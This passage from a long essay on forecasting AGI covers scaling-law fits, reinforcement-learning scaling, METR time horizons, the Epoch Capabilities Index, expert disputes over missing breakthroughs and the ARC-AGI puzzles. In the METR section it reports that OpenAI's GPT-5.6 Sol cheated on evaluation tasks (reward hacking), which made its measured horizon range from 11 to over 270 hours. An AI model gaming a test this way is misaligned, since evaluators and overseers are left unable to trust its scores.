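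Part of the problem came from rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The rest came from the fitting software stopping too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The early stop also explained the team's narrow error margins. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such narrow margins would have required about 600,000 training runs.

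| | Hoffmann and colleagues, published constants | Besiroglu and colleagues, refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Chinchilla: size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla: data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla: predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both: size term | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Ten times both: data term | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Ten times both: predicted loss | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two versions predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but diverge at larger scales. The published constants put the larger model's loss slightly below the refit's floor, which no model can ever reach if the refit is right. Reaching a loss of 1.89 would take about five times Chinchilla's computing power according to the published constants, but a hundred times according to the refit.

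The practical advice still held, though. The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla and the one its two other methods of analysis had suggested. The published formula implied about 70.

Scaling-law extrapolations can be unreliable even without a software error, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits*. They took four sets of training runs from the literature, fitted the same five-constant law in the standard way, and searched for other sets of constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits.

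Some of that spread comes from the standard fitting procedure, which often stops short of the best available fit. But on an artificial data set, two fits still differed by a factor of about 75 even though both were provably within 1% of the optimum. The constants can offset each other, so a higher floor with steeper exponents looks much the same over the range of the data as a lower floor with gentler ones.

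These factors matter less than they seem to for someone who only cares about the loss. The curve is nearly flat at large scale, so a small disagreement about loss becomes a huge disagreement about cost. In the table, the two predictions for the larger model are only 4% apart. A developer who scales up by a factor of ten at a time and refits after each step also runs much less risk than one who scales up by a factor of 300 at once. But a forecaster trying to predict what a loss target will cost in several years can't avoid the problem, even with more careful fitting.

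The scaling laws lack a derivation. Hoffmann and colleagues had some theory for the shape of their formula, which splits the error in a way that statisticians have long used. Results for much simpler networks suggest that both exponents should be about one half, but the fitted exponents were 0.34 and 0.28, which nobody had predicted. They also noticed that the trend in the best achievable loss bends slightly as models grow, so a line fitted to small models gives different predictions from one fitted to large models. They left this for later work. Three years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still called it unclear why loss follows a power law at all.

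A fitted law can still be a good planning tool, and the industry's later behaviour is an example. Developers have largely abandoned the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times as many as the rule gives. The rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but a company also pays to run the model for customers, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

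The refitted law predicts that if Meta had used the same computing power in the recommended proportions, on a model more than three times the size, the loss would have been only about 0.01 lower. This estimate is rough because Meta used different data. Low's group and von Braun made the same sort of trade-off between rocket designs.

### What lower loss buys

Developers build models to perform tasks, but the scaling law behind Chinchilla predicted only that it would have a lower loss than Gopher, not how it would score on exams. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from anatomy to law, which was over 7 points better than Gopher. The gains varied by subject. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 14 points in anatomy, but it scored 32% to Gopher's 37% in college mathematics and also did worse in econometrics and formal logic. Some of these subject tests have only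 about a hundred questions, so a gap of a few points may be luck. Still, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on a collection of mathematics problems, yet its college mathematics score was only a little above the 25% expected from guessing.

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are things like commas and the ends of familiar phrases. The tokens that matter most to a user, such as the result of a calculation or the line of code that contains a bug, barely affect the average. A model can therefore get much better at predicting them with little change in its loss, and its loss can improve even if it gets no better at them.

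The best evidence that developers can sometimes predict abilities comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI said it had forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its computing power, including its final loss on a body of code and its success rate on a set of short programming problems. However, this is the company's own account, and the programming forecast needed a separate curve fitted to programming scores. The report also described a test on which extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong answer. The test involved judging a bet by what was known when someone made it, and larger models had done progressively worse on it until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

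Kaplan and colleagues found that when they tested models on kinds of text the models had not trained on, the loss was higher than on the training kind by a roughly constant amount, and the two losses fell together. So the laws predict loss on new kinds of text much better than they predict performance on tasks.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The laws above describe the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, many gains have come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Developers have applied it to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and the resulting models write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers can now also use more computing power for practice during training and for longer working on each question.

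When OpenAI introduced o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of the computing power used, both in practice and in working on the problems, so each equal gain took several times as much computing power as the one before. The computing-power axis had no figures, so outsiders could see the trend but couldn't use it for planning. The curve must also flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

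Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) supplied a formula in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip used to train models) testing different recipes for reinforcement learning, and found that an S-shaped curve described the results:

score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing power spent so far and R is the score at the start. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example where R is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the model scores 40% when C equals M, 56% at ten times that computing power, and just under 60% at a hundred times. Using a recipe assembled from their tests, the researchers extended a single run to 100,000 GPU-hours and found that the curve had predicted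 its score on held-out problems well.

This makes reinforcement learning more predictable than it was, but each prediction applies to only one recipe. Some of the choices the researchers tested changed only how fast the score rose, while others changed its ceiling. The curve can show early that a recipe has a low ceiling and that spending more on it would be a waste, but it can't help anyone find a recipe with a higher one. This is a small, measurable version of Dreyfus's man in the tree, although the researchers did find better recipes by trial and error. The curve also describes scores on problems like those in training, and gives little evidence of whether practice at mathematics helps with legal work.

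These new ways of spending have also complicated the simplest trend, the growth in computing power used to train leading models. According to Epoch AI, that computing power has grown more than fourfold a year since around 2010, and better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. At the fourfold rate, the hundredfold increase in the worked example above takes a little over three years.

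In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI has not published the figures.

Epoch AI's explanation was that extra reinforcement learning had begun to give a better return on spending than a larger first stage. Developers had used far less computing power on reinforcement learning than on the first stage, so they could multiply it many times over without adding much to the total cost. OpenAI was also in a hurry, and adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model is quicker than training and refining a huge one. Epoch AI did not expect the pause to last, because once reinforcement learning costs as much as the first stage, scaling it up means scaling up the whole budget. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computing power.

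So a smaller training budget produced a better model, which nobody could have predicted from Hoffmann's formula. A better propellant would similarly improve a rocket, but the rocket equation includes exhaust speed, while a formula for loss on text has no term for reinforcement learning. This suggests that a slowdown in one kind of scaling need not slow progress. It also means that a good part of recent progress came from a source that the scaling laws never covered and whose limits people have only begun to measure.

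### A rocket equation or a table of thrusts

Optimists sometimes call scaling laws the rocket equation of AI, and they have a reasonable case. The laws let developers commit large sums to a single training run with a fair idea of the loss the model will reach. Extrapolations by factors of a hundred or more have succeeded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of ways to forecast AGI, counts scaling laws among the few inputs with real predictive value because of their "empirical regularity". (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, under human direction and checking.) The laws are only fits to data, but that is a weak objection, because engineers also measured the exhaust speeds they put into the rocket equation, and much of engineering rests on measured curves.

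Sceptics reply that a scaling law is more like an engine builder's table of thrust for engines of different sizes. Such a table is useful, and the builder can confidently extend it a little way. But thrust doesn't appear in the ideal rocket equation, so the table alone isn't enough to work out whether a rocket would leave Earth orbit. That calculation requires the exhaust speed, the masses and the speed needed for the trip.

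The comparison is unfair to scaling laws in one respect, since few engine builders would extrapolate a thrust table by a factor of a hundred. But the sceptics are right on the main point. The target for the Moon was a speed, which is also what the rocket equation calculates. A scaling law predicts a loss, and nobody knows what loss corresponds to AGI under any definition.

The floor, E, is hard to use as a destination because the law doesn't predict how much ability a model gains as its loss nears that floor. By the refitted law, Chinchilla's loss was already within 9% of the floor, but the model scored close to chance on college mathematics. The last few per cent may contain most of what matters, since a perfect predictor of human writing would have to know whatever the writers knew. Otherwise, the distance to the floor is a poor measure of ability.

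Pessimists face the same difficulty. A position paper by Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argues that systems of several cooperating models are a better route to AGI. It cites the Kaplan and Hoffmann papers as evidence that scaling a single model brings "diminishing returns at prohibitive costs". The formulas do predict this for loss. But a 6% fall in loss might matter very little or a great deal, depending on which tasks it affects, and the Kaplan and Hoffmann papers don't show which.

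The first condition for a known plan was a theory that predicts results from resources. Frontier AI meets it fairly well for the next model's average error, if that model is not too much larger than the last and developers build it in much the same way. Reinforcement learning meets it within a single recipe. Developers mostly find out what a model can do by training it and then testing it. Apollo's engineers tested everything too, but they usually had a calculation to compare the results with, so they knew something was wrong when the two didn't match. When a new model does unexpectedly well or badly at a task, developers often have no such calculation.

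## Measuring the distance left to AGI

Kennedy's goal was to land a man on the Moon and return him safely, so it was clear when Apollo 11 had achieved it. His planners also knew how far away the Moon was and could use that distance to calculate how heavy a rocket they needed. People who work on AGI have neither advantage. They define it in different ways, so they disagree widely about how far today's models are from it, and at least one senior person in the industry thinks it has already been reached.

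### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that such a system has to be good at many kinds of work and do them without a person directing each step. Whether a system qualifies depends heavily on how one counts "most". If the count includes nursing and plumbing, no program confined to a computer can qualify.

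If AGI only has to do desk work, it is closer, but current models still seem to fall short. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on one that requires automating a whole multi-step workflow. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is a small research group, so its standard may be higher than that of most offices.

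*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities that psychologists use to describe human intelligence, such as reasoning, working memory and vision. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so extending the trend in the same way gives no date for that ability. A model could score 90% and still be unable to remember what a colleague taught it a few days earlier.

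The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, uses a much stricter definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that is very bad at some jobs could still meet OpenAI's definition, but being very bad at even one of these occupations would disqualify it here. Models that don't yet meet one employer's ordinary standard are clearly far from meeting this definition.

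Such differences can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks AGI has arrived. In April 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models were "going to go to AGI". At the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September he said "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Android Authority. He didn't declare it on OpenAI's behalf, and said AGI no longer triggered anything in the company's contracts and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

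In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) replied that Brockman was using AGI as the marketing term it had become. Only days before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Astra got one of its best results on ARC Prize's test of unfamiliar games, but ARC Prize said this did not prove AGI because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound. In November, the business professor Ethan Mollick called a newer Anthropic model only "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", as the blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

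Brockman may be right under some definition of AGI, but none of these reports includes one from him. Under his company's definition, his claim is hard to reconcile with a 41% score on workflows and with Epoch's findings.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, avoids having to define AGI by measuring a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its current procedure.

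METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs a model six times on every task and has a program mark the results. Finally it fits a curve, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. In other words:

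chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, H is 17.4 hours and the model succeeds 80% of the time on 3.1-hour tasks, which makes k about 0.8. By this curve, the model should complete a one-hour task 91% of the time. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about three and a half minutes or less, though METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them properly would require many more very short tasks.

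A 17-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

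| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
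| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The first two rows come from METR's (2026) January re-estimate on a larger set of tasks. The rest come from METR's later data file, as copied in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The two groups of rows aren't quite comparable, because in March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, which cut Opus 4.6's figure from 14.5 hours to 12.0. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older set and 3.6 hours on the new one.

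The rise from 3.5 minutes to many hours in three years is still far larger than any of these errors. METR's 2025 paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.3 a year. Poleg reports more recent fits with doubling times of 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023, which multiply it by about 3.8 and 7 a year. METR's January release gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which would multiply it by 17 a year. So the estimated pace depends a good deal on which year the fit starts from.

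The 80% column matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Its horizons are four to ten times shorter than those at 50%. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice as long as GPT-5.2's at 50% reliability, but only four minutes longer at 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon was much shorter than Opus 4.6's at 50% but longer at 80%.

### Above sixteen hours

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. The fitted curve needs failures as well as successes to locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so when a model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of long ones. That is why Mythos Preview's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a difference of almost a year of progress at a doubling every 129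 days.

In June METR had a different problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tasks. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR said it did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The choice of how to score the cheating runs alone made the highest estimate at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to 19 months of progress at the 129-day rate.

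On 20 November METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress was still exponential on tasks that a program can check, but the models were weaker where success took judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also marked philosophical arguments less well than people did.

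METR had warned about much of this. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking, and it found that models did worse on messier work and when people judged the whole result. It also compares models with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who is slower than a colleague who knows it well. Most importantly, it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in the best and worst fields differed a thousandfold and doubled every 129 days, the worst field would be three and a half years behind the best.

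Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses the objection that the tasks are unrealistic, but it also quotes the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show far shorter horizons than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing.

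The OpenAI figures support his claim about the level. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. If each task takes the midpoint of its range, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours by the autumn. That is far below the 17 hours METR measured for Mythos Preview in the spring.

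On this rough calculation, though, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart. Naam's point about the growing gap concerns 80% reliability, where progress may well have been slower. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so it isn't limited to tasks whose length can be measured in hours. Epoch AI fits an ability number for each model and a difficulty number for each benchmark, so that a model's expected score depends on the gap between the two. Models from different years often took none of the same tests, but they can be compared through other models that took both sets. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of linking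 a sound basis for extrapolation.

Epoch's index scores GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. Epoch estimates that scores have risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The index gives a steadier picture of progress than the time horizon does, and it is less sensitive to any single set of tasks or scoring rule.

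No ECI score has been defined as AGI. The size of a point is a convention, and the scale has no human reference score. Epoch could add one by having people take the tests, but the result would depend on who they were. Hardly anyone knows research mathematics, programming and biology well enough to do well on all of them, so an ordinary graduate would probably score far below today's models. A panel of specialists would do much better than the graduate. The two models with the highest ECI scores are also among the six that failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees, so the index evidently doesn't measure everything an employer wants.

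Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way a thermometer does, where one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. A ten-point gain may therefore be a small improvement in one part of the scale and an enormous one in another. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Time horizons have the same problem. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks and going from one-year to two-year tasks are both one doubling, but nobody knows whether they are equally hard.

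### Moving the destination

Suppose we ignore all this and treat AGI as a model that can do a task of a certain length. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 9.6 times Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours, or 3.3 doublings away. At 129 days per doubling, a model would reach it 421 days after April 2026, in June 2027. At 188 days per doubling, it would do so in December 2027. The table repeats the calculation for other targets. The 80% rows start from 3.1 hours and use the same doubling times, since METR finds that the two trends are very similar.

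| Destination | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 188 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| One working month, 80% success | April 2028 | March 2029 |
| One working year, 50% success | September 2028 | October 2029 |
| One working year, 80% success | July 2029 | January 2031 |
| Ten working years, 50% success | November 2029 | July 2031 |

Raising the threshold for AGI from month-long tasks to ten-year tasks makes the required task 120 times longer, but it delays the date by only two and a half years at the faster rate and three and a half at the slower one. This is probably the best argument the optimists have against Evans. If growth stays exponential, we don't need to know exactly how far away AGI is, because even a large error about the distance changes the date by only a few years.

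But the argument depends heavily on growth staying exponential. If the first doubling took 129 days and each later one took 10% longer than the one before, the same change of target would add four and a half years instead of two and a half. The argument also depends on AGI corresponding to some point on this axis. A model might complete software projects of any length and still be unable to choose a worthwhile research question, in which case none of the dates in the table would be the date of AGI.

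### Evans's chart

In 2024 Evans wrote that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and draw a line showing when ChatGPT would catch up. Less than a year later, METR published something close to that chart. Its vertical axis is human working time, it covers models from 2019 onwards, and anyone can extend the line, as the table above does. For software tasks that a program can mark, Evans's objection no longer holds as he worded it.

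But METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so no point on its chart stands for a person. A good engineer can spend ten years on one project, and nobody has a principled way to decide how long a task a model would have to complete to match a person. Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that no measure of the distance to AGI is possible, because for some problems there is no way to tell whether a given step brings the solver any closer. His example is trying to cover a chessboard with dominoes after two opposite corners have been removed. Someone can try arrangements for years without making progress, or notice that each domino covers one square of each colour and that the missing corners were the same colour, and know at once that it can't be done.

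Roitblat thinks general intelligence itself is a problem of this kind. That seems too strong, given how steadily models have improved at things people once thought would require general intelligence, but it fits some of the missing abilities much better. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Hendrycks's team gave both models zero for long-term memory. No one can extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero, so the next model might succeed at these tasks, or models might keep failing at them for twenty years.

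NASA's planners in 1961 had a fixed target and knew the size of the rocket they needed to within a factor of about two. Frontier AI is closest to this on software tasks with checkable results, where a forecaster can pick a task length and predict when AI will reach it with an error of a few years. The distance to AGI, as defined by OpenAI or the Forecasting Research Institute, is still unknown, and Evans's objection still applies.

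## The dispute over missing breakthroughs

Nobody can measure the distance to AGI, so people in the field disagree about whether reaching it is a matter of execution or still requires a conceptual breakthrough. Deferring to experts doesn't resolve the dispute, because several of the sceptics helped invent the methods that the optimists want to scale.

### The case that the ideas are in hand

Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". He said the insights that led to GPT-4 and o3 had been hard to find but would take the field very far. He described most of the path ahead as lit, with the dark areas shrinking fast. He was in effect saying that the route is known, though he did not say what the dark areas were.

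Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more detailed argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He estimated that bigger budgets, better chips and more efficient algorithms had multiplied the effective computing power behind the leading model by roughly 100,000 between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student. He expected another increase of about 100,000 times by 2027, which he thought would produce systems that could do an AI researcher's job. He wrote that people only had to believe in "straight lines on a graph" to accept this.

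He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", the removal of simple handicaps. One was that models answered without first working through the problem, and he suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and check their work. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, which does roughly that. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that spring, so he may have known what was coming. Much of the progress since then has come from unhobbling, and less than he expected has come from larger training runs, if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right.

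Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) of a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what models can do. Sarma and colleagues call him a "scaling maximalist" and report his prediction at Davos that month that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning scales much as the first stage of training does. Greg Brockman goes further and thinks AGI has already arrived.

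### The case that something is missing

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it bet on scaling. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He did not think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, because they generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably have a less impressive career than a talented student who practised for 100. He later added that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

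Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is in between. He said in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of an AGI system and might be all of it. He guessed that AGI would also take one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer or of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects LLMs as the route altogether. According to Sarma and colleagues, he thinks they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. He wants to replace them with systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world, without predicting text. He has also argued that errors must accumulate in anything that writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course,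 an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. Reasoning models are fairly good evidence against this argument. They often write more than 10,000 tokens before answering and give better answers as a result, because they can notice and correct mistakes.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests described below, thinks deep learning is good at recognising patterns but needs to be combined with a search through possible programs so that a system can put together a new procedure for a new problem. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, suspects that several ideas are missing and that nobody can name them all. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023),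 he criticised people who infer that AGI is near from not seeing any blockers. He argued that they don't know what general intelligence consists of, so they can't expect to notice which parts are missing.

Everyone quoted in this dispute except Benson-Tilsen has a financial or career stake in it. Altman, Amodei and Brockman raise capital to scale models, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet have each founded a company to look for something other than larger LLMs, so they benefit as much from the belief that new ideas are needed as Altman does from the belief that the path is known.

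### Surveys and expert panels

The figure sceptics quote most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (March 2025) surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of all respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

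The respondents chose to take part, and most did not work at the companies that train the largest models. The panel worked around the time reasoning models first appeared, so it isn't clear whether respondents counted them among the current approaches. The question did not specify a date or ask what would be needed besides scaling. A respondent who thought AGI required scaling plus five years of routine algorithmic work could have answered "very unlikely", and so could one who thought it required a new science of the mind. The 76% is therefore decent evidence that researchers doubted scaling alone would be enough, but weak evidence of whether they thought reaching AGI was a matter of executing a known plan.

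In November 2026, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) reported on the limits of scaling. AI100, based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. This year's panel had 12 members and was chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, so its conclusions are a committee's judgement, not the results of a poll. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that the computing power for frontier models costs too much. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase.

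The panel's finding is weaker than the headline because it does not predict a halt. The panel thinks one way of spending money is reaching its limits and another is taking over. In a summary reproduced in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), it writes that these constraints are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". Inference-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. The panel adds that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five.

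Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from the same institute that hosts AI100, states that "AI capability is not plateauing" and is accelerating. This is compatible with the AI100 finding, since the Index reports on what models can do and the AI100 finding concerns one of the inputs. Part of the Index's evidence is shaky, though. It cites scores rising from 60% to nearly 100% in a year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that OpenAI stopped trusting in February after finding faulty tests and signs that models had trained on some of the problems.

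Sarma and colleagues call this dispute arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They divide it into whether scaling will keep delivering gains and whether those gains, if they continue, add up to general intelligence. In their account, optimists think AGI requires "executing the current [paradigm] at sufficient scale", with small improvements along the way. Pessimists range from people who want a better architecture to people who think fluent language involves no understanding. Some pessimists add that current models could not invent their own successors, because that would take the kind of conceptual leap they lack.

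Their proposed test is to watch what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the informative result would be whether models also improve on tasks unlike any they have trained on. This is a sensible test, but it depends on unfamiliar tasks, which test designers have found hard to keep supplying.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

Critics who doubt that LLMs can reason abstractly claim that the models retrieve and recombine patterns from their training, so they fail when a problem requires a rule that was not in it. Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* introduced a test of this and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a program that plays chess superbly after millions of games may be less intelligent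 than a child who learns the rules in an afternoon.

Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that young children grasp, such as counting, symmetry and objects that move until they hit something.

For five years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in scale. Then in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called the result a surprising and important step, though OpenAI had trained that model on some of ARC's public puzzles, and the version it sold the following spring scored 53%. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored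 98%, for about 50 cents a puzzle.

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet runs with Mike Knoop, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Groups of ordinary people could collectively solve every puzzle, while the leading models scored in the low single digits. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize scores a model on each level by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the model takes, then squaring the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore scores 1% on that level. Models initially scored less than 1%.

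| Test | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3, 0% (2020); GPT-4o, 5% (2024) | o3 preview, 75.7–87.5% (December 2024); Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Low single digits | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% (February 2026) |
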